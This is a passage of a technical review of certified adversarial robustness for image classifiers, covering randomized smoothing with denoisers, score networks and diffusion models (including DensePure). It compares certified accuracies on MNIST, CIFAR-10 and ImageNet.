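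At σ = 0.6, the density model reduced the certified radius for only 26 of the 10,000 test images, in one case from 0.55 to 0.40. For another image, it raised the radius from 0.06 to 0.60. A shift in the bias would have reduced the radius for some digits about as much as it raised it for others, so the theorem cannot explain these results. Unequal variation is a more likely explanation. Many pixels near the edge of a digit image are almost always black, and training on clean digits does little to constrain the weights on them.

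Their second method, XHAT, replaces the fixed classifier with a new one trained on images denoised by the density model, which stays fixed. For each training image, XHAT takes 16 gradient steps to search for the change to the image, of length at most 1.0, that most increases the classifier's loss after noise and denoising. It then adjusts the classifier to reduce the loss on the changed image. XHAT had higher certified accuracy than the same training without the search. It also did better than SmoothAdv, a 2019 method that trains a base classifier on noisy adversarial examples without denoising them.

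They compared it with "analysis by synthesis" (ABS), the defence with the best reported results on MNIST. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) gives each digit its own variational autoencoder, a generative model that turns a short list of numbers into an image. To classify an input, the program searches each model for the image that best matches it, then compares how well the ten models fit the input. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that ABS would be hard to extend to datasets with many classes, since every class needs its own model and gradient search at test time.

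The table gives accuracies in per cent on MNIST.

| Classifier | Type of figure | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no density model | certified | 71 | 30 | 7 | 1 |
| Linear, with density model | certified | 88 | 77 | 56 | 28 |
| XHAT | certified | 98 | 95 | 81 | 57 |
| ABS | accuracy under the attacks tried | 92 | 85 | 80 | 67 |

Unlike the other figures, those for ABS are upper bounds on robust accuracy. Schott and colleagues measured them by attacking ABS with many methods, including one designed for it, and a better attack could only lower the result. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) treats them as an upper bound for this reason. A certified accuracy, such as XHAT's, is a lower bound, apart from a small probability of failure. At radii 0.5 and 1.0, the lower bound for XHAT is clearly above the upper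 bound for ABS, so XHAT is more robust. At 1.5, the figures are too close to tell which is more robust. At 2.0, the comparison is also unresolved, because the true accuracy may be higher than 57% for XHAT and lower than 67% for ABS. With σ = 0.6, certifying a radius of 2.0 requires 99.96% of the votes, which is why Saremi and Srivastava used a million noisy copies per image for XHAT and suggested trying a larger σ.

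XHAT provides no evidence about undefended classifiers because its classifier trains on denoised adversarial examples. The results for linear classifiers provide limited evidence. Noise does not mislead a linear classifier in the way it misleads a deep network trained on clean images, so the MNIST experiment did not test the main difficulty.

Saremi and Srivastava also proposed taking a random walk from the posterior mean x̂(y), guided by a second energy function for much fainter noise, and then denoising once more. They showed sample digits for 100 steps of this walk but certified nothing with it because of the computation involved. The walk also differs from drawing a posterior sample. It uses y only to set its starting point, so the result of a long enough walk would no longer depend on the input, and they rely on the walk being short enough to stay within one class.

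### Denoised smoothing on photographs

Salman and colleagues took on the harder case of deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They trained a separate denoiser D for each noise level and used f(D(y)) as the base classifier, with the pretrained classifier f fixed. The denoisers were DnCNN and MemNet, two existing convolutional networks for restoring images. They compared two training objectives:

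- Squared error: minimise the average of ‖D(x + ε) − x‖².
- Stability: minimise the average of ℓ(F(D(x + ε)), f(x)).

In the second objective, F gives the fixed classifier's class probabilities, f(x) is the label it gives the clean image, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. This objective needs no human labels because its target is the classifier's own label. Using the true labels instead gave similar results. A hybrid method first trains a denoiser with squared error, then fine-tunes it for stability.

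Only the squared-error objective amounts to modelling noisy images, because its optimum is the posterior mean, from which the score can be computed. The stability objective requires only that the classifier give D(y) the right label, even if D(y) does not look like the clean image. The denoiser and classifier together form one long network, so training for stability is a form of training on noisy images with the later layers frozen. Its success is therefore little evidence about generative models. The hybrid is an intermediate case, since it starts from an approximate posterior mean and then moves away from it. In one example, a picture of an elephant at noise level 1.0, the hybrid denoiser left strange artefacts that the squared-error denoiser did not, although the hybrid gave better certificates.

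The objectives also need different access to the classifier. Squared-error training needs none. Training for stability requires gradients through F, which the classifier's owner can compute but a customer who can only send queries cannot. For this query-only case, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser on substitute classifiers, hoping it would also work on the hidden one. On CIFAR-10, the hybrid did about as well with one substitute as with 14, the most they used, whereas training for stability from scratch needed many, especially under heavy noise.

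The certified accuracies below are percentages for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. At each radius, Salman and colleagues report the best result across noise levels and denoisers.

| Dataset | Base classifier | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Undefended, no denoiser | 32 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet | Denoiser, query-only access | 48 | 31 | 12 | 4 |
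| ImageNet | Denoiser, full access | 50 | 33 | 14 | 6 |
| ImageNet | Trained on noisy images | 62 | 52 | 39 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended, no denoiser | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Denoiser, query-only access | 45 | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Denoiser, full access | 56 | 41 | 19 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | Trained on noisy images | 59 | 45 | 21 | 13 |

At radius 0.5 on ImageNet, adding a denoiser raised the same classifier's certified accuracy from 4% to about a third. On CIFAR-10, denoising with full access to the classifier came within a few points of training the classifier on noisy images. However, the best CIFAR-10 denoisers were trained with the stability objective, so this result is due mostly to a method that does not model noisy images.

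The CIFAR-10 figures at radius 1.5 mean very little. A classifier that returned the same label for every image would have a certified accuracy of 10% at any radius, exactly the same as the query-only system's. The query-only system labelled only 16% of unattacked images correctly at this noise level. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so a constant answer would be right only 0.1% of the time, and even the small figures there are informative.

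To save computation, Salman and colleagues certified with 10,000 noisy copies per image, a tenth of the usual number. This lowered the largest radius they could certify from 3.8σ to about 3.2σ, and they note that more copies would improve all their results.

The classifier needed no retraining, but a new denoiser had to be trained for each noise level. On ImageNet, training a denoiser with squared error took about 9 hours on four graphics cards. Fine-tuning it for stability added 36 to 42 hours, and training for stability from scratch required too much computation to attempt. Later work, including *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), treats the need to train a denoiser as the original method's main drawback.

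### A test on four commercial services

Salman and colleagues had customers of image-recognition services in mind, so they also tried the method on four such services: Azure Computer Vision, Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition and Clarifai. They took each service's highest-confidence label as its answer and had no information about the underlying models. The test used 100 random ImageNet images with 100 noisy copies each, mainly at σ = 0.25. One denoiser was trained on squared error alone. Three others were hybrids, each fine-tuned with a different ResNet as a substitute for the services' models.

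On all four services, both kinds of denoiser gave higher certified accuracy than smoothing the service directly, and the hybrids generally did best. The hybrids were trained without any information from the services, so what they learned from public classifiers carried over to private ones.

The test shows that the method can work through queries alone, but it measures the benefit only roughly. With 100 images, the sampling error is about five percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. With 100 noisy copies of each image and a failure probability of 0.1%, even a unanimous vote only guarantees that the winning class's probability is at least 0.933, which limits the radius to 0.375. Salman and colleagues repeated the test on Azure with 1,000 copies, and therefore 1,000 queries, per image. This raised the certified accuracies, as expected.

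### One score network for all noise levels

Training a separate denoiser for each noise level repeats much of the work, because the noisy-image distributions at nearby levels are similar. *Provable Defense by Denoised Smoothing with Learned Score Function* (Lee, 2021) replaces these denoisers with one network s(y, σ) that estimates the score at every noise level. Substituting the learned score into the posterior-mean formula gives the denoiser.

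The network was NCSNv2, which Song and Ermon had designed for generating images. Its training added noise to clean images at 20 evenly spaced levels from 0.05 to 1.0. The loss at each level is the squared error between s(y, σ) and (x − y)/σ², weighted by σ² so that all levels count about equally. Training uses no classifier or labels, so the same network can denoise images for any classifier that takes the same kind of images. Of the three systems, this one is closest to the diffusion models that followed.

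On ImageNet, with the same ResNet-50 as before, Lee reached certified accuracies of 41% at radius 0.5, 24% at 1.0 and 11% at 1.5. Salman and colleagues' best figures were 33%, 14% and 6%, from denoisers fine-tuned on that classifier. Their query-only figures of 31%, 12% and 4% are the fairer comparison, because Lee's network had no access to the classifier either. Lee's certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was twice the query-only figure.

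The CIFAR-10 results are more mixed. At radius 0.5, the score network reached 42%, compared with 41% for the older method with full access and 20% with query-only access. At 1.0, it reached 19%, compared with 19% and 13%. At 1.25, its 11% equalled the query-only figure but fell short of the 16% for full access, and at 1.5 its 6% was below both. Lee describes the method as better than the original on CIFAR-10, but it beat the full-access version only at the two smallest radii compared, 0.25 and 0.5.

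Part of the improvement may come from a better network, since NCSNv2 and DnCNN have different designs. Lee separately tested the effect of sharing one network across noise levels, by training the same kind of score network on one level at a time. The network trained on all levels gave higher certified accuracy. Lee attributes this to strong noise placing training examples in regions that faint noise rarely reaches, which improves the score estimates there.

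Another experiment paired the denoiser with four undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers. The classifiers with higher accuracy on clean images also had higher certified accuracy. Lee attributes this to the denoiser not being fitted to any particular classifier. If that holds generally, a defender can improve the certificate by switching to a more accurate classifier without changing the denoiser.

Lee also built a multi-step denoiser that looks for the most probable clean image, whereas the one-step version estimates the posterior mean, the average of all possible clean images. Each step moves the image towards higher density, according to the score network, and back towards the noisy observation. The noise level given to the network falls from 1.0 to 0.01 over 32 steps. In the earlier example with three points, the most probable clean point behind an observation of 0 is −1 or +1, so this method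 would avoid the error caused by using the posterior mean. The most probable image can still belong to the wrong class if the right class contains many images that are each individually unlikely.

The many-step version also works with non-Gaussian noise, whereas the simple form of the posterior-mean formula does not. Its search for the most probable image needs only the density of the noise. Lee used the same score network with Laplace and uniform noise, which give certificates for changes measured by the sum of their absolute values, and found the results comparable to those of classifiers trained on each kind of noise. A theorem in the paper bounds the many-step method's error if the clean image sits at a peak of the image density and the density falls steadily around it, but nobody has shown that photographs meet these conditions.

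### The remaining gap to noise-trained classifiers

Adding a denoiser provided certificates for an undefended classifier that it could not get alone. On CIFAR-10 at small radii, its certified accuracy was also close to that of a network trained on noisy images. At radius 0.25, Lee reached 60%, compared with 59% for the noise-trained network.

On ImageNet the gap remained wide, especially at large radii. At radius 0.5, the noise-trained ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of 52%, compared with 41% for the score network. At radius 1.5, it had 29%, compared with 11%. Accuracy on unattacked images was also lower. The full-access system of Salman and colleagues, in the configuration that did best at radius 1.0, labelled 38% of unattacked images correctly, compared with 62% for the noise-trained network.

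Even this comparison overstates how competitive the denoisers were, because plain training on noisy images was no longer the strongest method. In a later table of published results, *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) lists SmoothAdv, without extra training data, at 58% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 and 38% at radius 1.0. The score network reached 42% and 19% at the same radii.

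The denoiser seems to have been the weak part on ImageNet. Salman and colleagues tested classifiers with 18, 34 and 50 layers. For noise-trained versions, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose with depth from 36% to 44% to 52%. For undefended versions with a denoiser and full access, it rose only from 29% to 32% to 33%. A deeper classifier could do little with images that the denoiser had already damaged. Lee's gains with a different denoiser and the same 50-layer classifier support this explanation.

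Salman and colleagues called noise-trained classifiers an upper limit for their method, because only those classifiers could adapt fully to the noise. The theory does not impose this limit, since a noise-trained network only approximates the Bayes classifier. A good enough denoiser in front of a strong classifier could approximate the Bayes classifier better, particularly if each part had learned from more data than the noise-trained network. Carlini and colleagues suspect that Lee's improvements stayed small because the generative models of the time were not good enough. They tested this by replacing the denoiser with a pretrained diffusion model.

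## Diffusion models as ready-made denoisers

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues built a denoised smoothing system entirely from published parts: a pretrained diffusion model and a pretrained image classifier. They call the method diffusion denoised smoothing and write that it needs no new technical ideas. It takes fewer than 15 lines of code. On ImageNet, the system reached a certified accuracy of 71% at radius 0.5, compared with the 41% Lee reached a year earlier.

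### Matching the noise

Diffusion models learn from noisy images that differ slightly from those in randomized smoothing. During training, the program picks a timestep t and mixes a clean image x with standard Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √α_t x + √(1 − α_t) ε

The number α_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t increases, so the image fades while the noise grows. Randomized smoothing adds noise but leaves the image at full strength. Multiplying a smoothing copy x + δ by √α_t gives the image part the right strength, and the noise part then has variance α_t σ². Setting this equal to 1 − α_t gives the condition

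σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t, or equivalently α_t = 1/(1 + σ²)

The σ in this formula must be on the model's own scale. These diffusion models take pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the 0 to 1 scale on which researchers state noise levels and radii. Converting x to 2x − 1 also doubles the noise, so the condition becomes (2σ)² = (1 − α_t)/α_t, the form given in *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). This gives α_t = 0.8 for σ = 0.25, α_t = 0.5 for σ = 0.5, and α_t = 0.2 for σ = 1.0. Without the doubling, σ = 0.25 would give α_t = 0.94, and the network would be set to remove noise half as strong as the noise present.

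The base classifier then handles each noisy copy as follows.

1. Find the timestep. Search for the t at which α_t has the required value. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a schedule in which, with a small offset left out, α_t = cos²(πt/2T) for a model with T timesteps. The three noise levels then lie at about 30%, 50% and 70% of the way to pure noise.
2. Rescale. Convert the noisy copy to the −1 to 1 scale and multiply it by √α_t.
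3. Denoise once. The network returns a prediction ε̂ of the noise, and the program computes x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) ε̂)/√α_t.
4. Classify. Convert x̂ back to the classifier's scale and record the label.

The vote over many copies and the certificate are the same as in the procedure of Cohen and colleagues. Timesteps are whole numbers, so the match in the first step is only approximate. A poor match can reduce accuracy, but the certificate remains valid.

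Step 3 is equivalent to the earlier formula for the posterior mean. Dividing by √α_t gives the noisy image on the −1 to 1 scale minus 2σε̂, and the best possible prediction ε̂ equals the score multiplied by −2σ. One-shot denoising therefore estimates the posterior mean. Zhang and colleagues also bound the distance between the one-shot output and the posterior mean in terms of the network's loss. The bound is loose because even a perfect network has a positive loss whenever several clean images could have produced the noisy one.

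### Results in 2022

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters, trained without class labels. Their classifier was BEiT large, which has 305 million parameters and labels 88.6% of clean images correctly. They ran certification on 1,000 randomly chosen images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, and its last row shows the best figure at each radius among the noise-trained methods they compared.

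| System | Noise level σ | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model and BEiT | 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion model and BEiT | 0.50 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion model and BEiT | 1.00 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Best noise-trained method | varies | – | 57.0 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |

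The system led by 14 points at radius 0.5 and by 10 at radius 1.0. Carlini and colleagues claim a lead up to radius 2.0, but their table shows a slightly better method at 1.5 and 2.0. Those gaps of one or two points are about the size of the sampling error with 1,000 images, so it is fairer to call the methods tied at those radii. At radius 3.0, the system was 10 points behind.

It also lost much less accuracy on unattacked images. At the noise level that gave 71.1%, it labelled 82.8% of them correctly, compared with 66% and 68% for the two noise-trained methods that tied for the best result at radius 0.5.

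For CIFAR-10, the diffusion model had 50 million parameters. The classifier was a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. It had 87 million parameters and a clean accuracy of 97.9%. With 100,000 noisy copies of every test image, certified accuracy was 76.7% at radius 0.25, 63.0% at 0.5, 45.3% at 0.75 and 32.1% at 1.0. The results at the first three radii are for σ = 0.25, where the smoothed classifier labelled 88.1% of unattacked images correctly. The result at radius 1.0 is for σ = 0.5, where it labelled 77.0% correctly.

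Carlini and colleagues then fine-tuned the ViT on CIFAR-10 training images that they had noised and denoised. Accuracy on unattacked images rose to 91.2% at σ = 0.25 and 81.5% at σ = 0.5. Certified accuracy rose by about three points at every radius, to 79.3% at 0.25 and 35.5% at 1.0. The fine-tuned network is no longer an undefended classifier, because its training images had been noised and denoised. At radius 0.5, only the fine-tuned ViT beat the best noise-trained method. It had 65.5%, compared with 63.4% for SmoothAdv with extra training data and 63.0% for the undefended ViT.

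### Why one step beat many

Carlini and colleagues found that one-shot denoising works better than the standard random procedure with many steps, even though diffusion models produce their best pictures in many small steps. At σ = 1.0, one-shot denoising gave blurry pictures that mostly still showed the original object, while the many-step procedure gave sharp, realistic pictures that often showed something else. They call the invented details hallucination and attribute them to the fresh noise added at each step, which destroys some of the remaining information about the original.

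The many-step procedure invents details even when the model is exact, because it returns a posterior sample, and a sample has to fill in whatever the noise has hidden. Suppose the clean images that could lie behind a noisy copy show dogs with probability 0.7 and cats with probability 0.3. A posterior sample shows a cat 30% of the time whatever the original was, so a classifier that labels the sample is right with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. One-shot denoising returns the blurry average of the possible images instead. If the classifier recognises that average as a dog, it answers "dog" every time and is right with probability 0.7. One-shot denoising is therefore more accurate when the classifier can recognise the likelier class in the average. In the earlier example with three points, the sample did better because the average looked like the wrong class.

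Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, compared one-step and five-step denoising on 500 ImageNet images with the same classifier. Going from one step to five, with a single random result per noisy copy, lowered certified accuracy from 61.0% to 57.0% at radius 0.5 and from 28.0% to 22.2% at radius 1.5. Five steps also took more than four times as long.

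Another experiment by Carlini and colleagues suggests that the randomness of multi-step denoising lowers accuracy, rather than the number of steps. They tried a deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise and evaluates the diffusion model 35 times over 18 steps. CIFAR-10 classifiers labelled single denoised copies correctly more often with this sampler than with one-shot denoising at all three noise levels. For the ViT at σ = 1.0, accuracy rose from 50.8% to 54.0%. For a Wide-ResNet, a convolutional network with 36 million parameters, it rose from 35.8% to 53.8%.

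The Wide-ResNet evidently had far more trouble with blurry pictures than the ViT, and sharp pictures removed nearly all of the difference between the two models. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* also argues against many steps because errors accumulate from one step to the next. In the deterministic test, any such accumulation was too small to cancel the benefit. The obstacle is computation, since certification would need 35 times as many evaluations of the diffusion model.

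### Why the advantage fades at large radii

A large radius requires a high noise level, and accuracy on denoised copies falls quickly as the noise rises. In one CIFAR-10 test, the undefended ViT labelled 85.5% of single denoised copies correctly at σ = 0.25, 72.3% at 0.5 and 44.8% at 1.0.

Carlini and colleagues suspect hallucination here too. They think a diffusion model given a very noisy image produces features of another class instead of strengthening those of the right one. However, their illustrations show invented detail mainly in the many-step results, and the certified system uses one step. Blur is at least as likely a cause, because when very different clean images could have produced the noisy one, their average shows few clear features of any class.

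In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of accuracy with newer networks. They added noise to unattacked photographs, applied one-shot denoising, and passed the results to DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network from 2023, with a small additional network for each task. Faint noise made almost no difference. Heavy noise reduced classification accuracy by about 14 percentage points, from 94.9% to 80.6% for the smallest version of DINOv2 and from 97.5% to 83.5% for the largest. The experiment involved no certificates.

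Certifying a large radius also requires a nearly unanimous vote, and the diffusion system was often right without one. At σ = 1.0 on ImageNet, it labelled 60.0% of unattacked images correctly but certified only 13.1% at radius 3.0, about a fifth of those it got right. SmoothAdv labelled only 40% correctly but certified 20%, or half. Plain training on noisy images gave 44% and 12%, a ratio not much better than the diffusion system's. The advantage at large radii therefore comes from training methods that do more than add noise, such as SmoothAdv, which also searches for adversarial examples.

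The small number of noisy copies made the requirement even stricter. To certify a radius of 3.0 at σ = 1.0 with 10,000 copies, at most three votes can go to other labels. With 100,000 copies, about 100 votes can, or three times the share. Some of the competing figures come from 100,000 copies. The effect is probably small at radii further below the sampling ceiling of 3.2σ. When Lei and colleagues used ten times as many copies for their own network, certified accuracy rose by at most one point at any radius up to 2.5. They did not report results at radius 3.0, which is closest to the ceiling.

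### How much is due to the diffusion model?

Carlini and colleagues report a 30-point improvement on ImageNet over earlier denoised smoothing, from Lee's 41% to 71%. The two systems use different denoisers, classifiers and classifier training data. Lee used a ResNet-50, while Carlini and colleagues used BEiT, a much larger network whose pretraining included images from outside the standard ImageNet training set.

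Several of the CIFAR-10 results change only one part at a time, so they can be compared more closely. Zhang and colleagues combined a diffusion model from the same source with an undefended ResNet-110, the architecture Lee had used. Carlini and colleagues repeated their own experiment with the Wide-ResNet, which had been trained only on CIFAR-10 and labelled 95.2% of clean images correctly. Their ViT had first been trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of photographs. The diffusion models were trained only on CIFAR-10. The table gives certified accuracies in per cent, using the best noise level at each radius.

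| Denoiser | Classifier | Extra data | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee's score network | ResNet-110 | no | 60 | 42 | 28 | 19 |
| Diffusion model | ResNet-110 | no | 62.0 | 45.8 | 32.6 | 25.0 |
| Diffusion model | Wide-ResNet | no | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Diffusion model | ViT | yes | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Diffusion model | Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | no | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
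| Diffusion model | ViT, fine-tuned | yes | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
| None | Best noise-trained method | no | 71.0 | 60.4 | 52.4 | 39.8 |
| None | SmoothAdv | yes | 74.9 | 63.4 | 51.9 | 39.6 |

At radius 0.5, the undefended ViT was 21 points ahead of Lee. Replacing only the denoiser accounts for about 4 of those points, switching to a Wide-ResNet adds 10, and switching to a pretrained ViT adds 7. At radius 1.0, the denoiser accounts for a larger share of the gap, 6 of 13 points. These steps come from different research groups with separately trained classifiers, so a difference of two or three points between groups proves little.

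This calculation also depends on the order of the changes. With the older denoisers of Salman and colleagues, a deeper ImageNet classifier hardly improved the certificate because the images it received were damaged. A better denoiser may therefore help less by itself than by allowing a better classifier to improve the certificate. The table includes no experiment that combines an older denoiser with the ViT, which would settle the question.

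In one ablation experiment, Carlini and colleagues kept the ViT fixed and varied only the range of noise used to train the diffusion model. They trained seven models on CIFAR-10 and measured the ViT's accuracy on single denoised copies. A model trained at one noise level is an ordinary denoiser of the older kind. The table shows accuracies in per cent.

| Noise in the denoiser's training | Tested at σ = 0.25 | Tested at σ = 0.5 | Tested at σ = 1.0 |
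|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tested level | 79.0 | 60.1 | 35.5 |
| The three levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6 | 68.1 | 43.0 |
| All levels from 0 to 1.0 | 84.0 | 71.6 | 46.0 |
| The full range of a diffusion model | 85.5 | 72.3 | 44.8 |

Training on the full range of noise levels gained 6 to 12 points over training on the tested level alone. This is the clearest evidence that diffusion training itself helps, and it agrees with what Lee found for the score network. Most of the gain came from noise levels up to 1.0. Training on the much heavier noise needed to generate images from scratch gained about another point at the two lower levels and lost a point at the highest. The ablation does not measure the benefit of the larger, more modern network inside a diffusion model.

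Lei and colleagues re-ran diffusion denoised smoothing on ImageNet with a smaller vision transformer, which labels 81.35% of clean images correctly. Certified accuracy was 61.0% at radius 0.5 and 41.4% at radius 1.0, compared with 71.1% and 54.3% for BEiT. So the stronger classifier accounts for roughly 10 points of the 30-point gain at radius 0.5. The other 20 come from a better denoiser and the switch from a ResNet-50 to a vision transformer, and the available results do not separate the two. With the smaller classifier, diffusion denoised smoothing leads the best noise-trained method by 4 points instead of 14 at radius 0.5, and trails it by 3 at radius 1.0.

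Extra pretraining data may also make the comparison unfair, because most of the noise-trained methods had none. The Wide-ResNet allows a fairer comparison on CIFAR-10 because it was trained without extra data. As an undefended classifier, it came within half a point of the best comparable noise-trained method at radius 0.25, but fell 5 points short at 0.5 and 14 short at 1.0. It beat plain training on noisy images at every radius, though it was a larger network than Cohen and colleagues had used. After fine-tuning on denoised images, it beat the noise-trained methods at 0.25 and 0.5, even those with extra data.

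Fine-tuning also made up almost exactly for the Wide-ResNet's lack of extra pretraining data. The fine-tuned Wide-ResNet equalled or beat the undefended ViT at every radius. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ViT's original lead to its greater tolerance of the changes that noising and denoising make to an image, and fine-tuning gives the Wide-ResNet the same tolerance. On CIFAR-10, an undefended classifier therefore needed extra pretraining data to compete with the best noise-trained ones. Carlini and colleagues report no ImageNet results for a classifier trained without extra data.

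### The cost of a certificate

The method needs no training, and one diffusion model works for every noise level, but it is slow to run because each noisy copy has to pass through a large generative model. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy copies per second on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. At that rate, certifying one image with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes, and certifying all 10,000 test images at one noise level takes about two weeks on one card. Predicting a label without a radius, using 100 copies, takes about an eighth of a second.

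For ImageNet, they report a latency of "1.5 seconds per image" on the same type of card with a batch size of 32. This could mean 1.5 seconds per noisy copy or per batch of 32 copies. If it is per copy, certifying one image with 10,000 copies would take more than four hours, and certifying the 1,000 test images would take about 170 days per noise level. If it is per batch, certifying one image would take about eight minutes.

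Measurements by other groups, also with 10,000 copies, support the shorter time. Zhang and colleagues took 553 seconds to denoise the copies and 11 seconds to classify them with a ResNet-50, just over nine minutes in all. Lei and colleagues took 3 minutes 52 seconds on one card with their smaller transformer. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) reports about five minutes on eight older cards. A certificate on ImageNet took minutes rather than hours, and ten times as many copies would take ten times as long. In Zhang and colleagues' measurement, the denoiser took 98% of the time, so a faster classifier would save almost no time.

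Lei and colleagues later avoided the separate denoiser by training a single network to give similar internal representations to an image at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tuning it with labels on noisy images. The network certifies an ImageNet image in 6 seconds using 10,000 noisy copies. A deeper version, which takes 1 minute 41 seconds with 100,000 copies, reached certified accuracies of 40.0% at radius 1.5 and 32.6% at 2.0, slightly above the BEiT system's 38.1% and 29.5%. At radii 0.5 and 1.0, it reached 64.0% and 51.2%, below the BEiT system's 71.1% and 54.3%. They claim to beat diffusion denoised smoothing at every radius, but they compare against their own re-run of it with the smaller classifier. Their network must also be trained on noisy images, so the method can't be applied to an existing classifier. Diffusion denoised smoothing remains in use for that purpose, and *Dual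 Randomized Smoothing* (2025) builds its base classifiers this way.

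## Voting over several possible clean images

One-shot denoising gives the classifier a blurry average of the possible clean images, while many-step denoising gives it one sharp image that may show the wrong object. *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) draws many sharp images from each noisy copy, classifies each one, and takes a vote over the labels. This is the sample-and-vote method, with a diffusion model supplying the posterior samples.

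### DensePure step by step

1. Add noise. Add Gaussian noise of level σ to the input, then find the matching timestep and rescale, as in one-shot denoising.
2. Sample. Run the diffusion model's random reverse process 40 times from this one noisy copy. Each run takes 10 steps, evenly spaced over the timesteps that remain.
3. Classify. Label all 40 results with an undefended classifier.
4. Take the inner vote. The most common of the 40 labels becomes the label of this noisy copy.
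5. Take the outer vote. Repeat with fresh noise, 10,000 times for ImageNet or 100,000 times for CIFAR-10, and compute the certificate as usual.

The certificate holds because the inner procedure receives only the noisy copy y, not the original input. For a given y, it returns label c with a fixed probability h(y). An attacker who changes the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies but cannot change the function h. The Neyman–Pearson lemma also covers randomized rules that return c with probability h(y), so the radius formula stays the same, with p_A now averaged over both the smoothing noise and the inner randomness. The certified radius remains valid even when the samples are poor, although it can be smaller.

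The 40 inner labels still count as one vote because they all depend on the same noisy copy. An ImageNet certificate uses 400,000 labels but only 10,000 independent votes, so the largest possible radius remains 3.2σ.

### Why extra steps hurt without a vote and help with one

Carlini et al. and Lei et al. found that random many-step denoising lowers accuracy, but they used only one result per noisy copy. Xiao et al. varied the number of steps with and without the inner vote. More steps lowered certified accuracy without the vote, as in the earlier work, but raised it with the vote. Xiao et al. suspect that extra steps improve the images but also add randomness, which makes any one image more likely to show the wrong class.

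Let q be the probability that the classifier correctly labels a posterior sample from a given noisy copy. With one sample per copy, p_A is the average of q over all noisy copies. With many samples, the vote for each copy almost always gives its most probable label, so p_A becomes the share of copies for which that label is right.

Suppose there are only two plausible classes and q = 0.8 for every copy. One sample gives p_A = 0.8 and a radius of 0.84σ. A vote over five samples gives p_A ≈ 0.94 and a radius of 1.57σ. With 40 samples, the right label fails to win in only about 2 of 100,000 copies, and the radius reaches the sampling limit. The diffusion model and the classifier are the same in all three cases, and the vote only removes the variance that random sampling added. In the experiments, certified accuracy rose with the number of inner votes and levelled off at about 40.

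### The claim about dense regions

Xiao and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. They prove that the exact reverse process, started from an altered image x_a, returns a clean image x with density proportional to

p(x) exp(−‖x − x_a‖² / (2σ²))

This is the posterior distribution with x_a as the noisy image. Its density is high where clean images are both common and close to x_a, so most samples will belong to the correct class if that class is dense enough near x_a. The proof assumes that the image density p has two continuous derivatives and finite variance, and that the terms of the diffusion equation do not change too abruptly.

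A further theorem replaces the random sample with the single most probable clean image. Let x₀ be an image of the correct class and x₀′ an image of another class. Then x₀ is more probable than x₀′ as long as

(x_a − x₀)ᵀ(x₀′ − x₀) < σ² log(p(x₀)/p(x₀′)) + ‖x₀′ − x₀‖²/2

The boundary between two equally common images lies halfway between them. If they are 4 apart, σ = 1 and x₀ is ten times as common as the other, the boundary is about 2.58 from x₀ instead of 2. Applying the condition to every image of every other class leaves a convex region around x₀. The full robust region is the union of these regions over all images of the correct class, so it can extend well beyond the neighbourhood of any one image.

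The theorem explains why dense, well-separated classes should be robust, but it cannot be used to certify an image because p is unknown and finding the largest ball inside such a union is typically NP-hard. The theorem also concerns the most probable image, whereas DensePure's vote depends on the total probability of each class, and the two can give different labels. The reported radii come entirely from randomized smoothing.

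A real diffusion model only approximates the exact process. Xiao and colleagues relate the gap between the exact and the learned posterior to the network's error in estimating the score. Their formula averages that error over all noisy images, so the samples drawn for a particular noisy image could still be poor.

### DensePure's results and cost

The ImageNet experiments used the same diffusion model and undefended BEiT classifier as Carlini and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues re-ran one-shot denoising. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, using the best noise level for each radius.

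| Method | Test images | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot, as first published | 1,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| One-shot, re-run | 500 | 74.0 | 59.8 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 19.0 |
| DensePure | 500 | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 25.8 |

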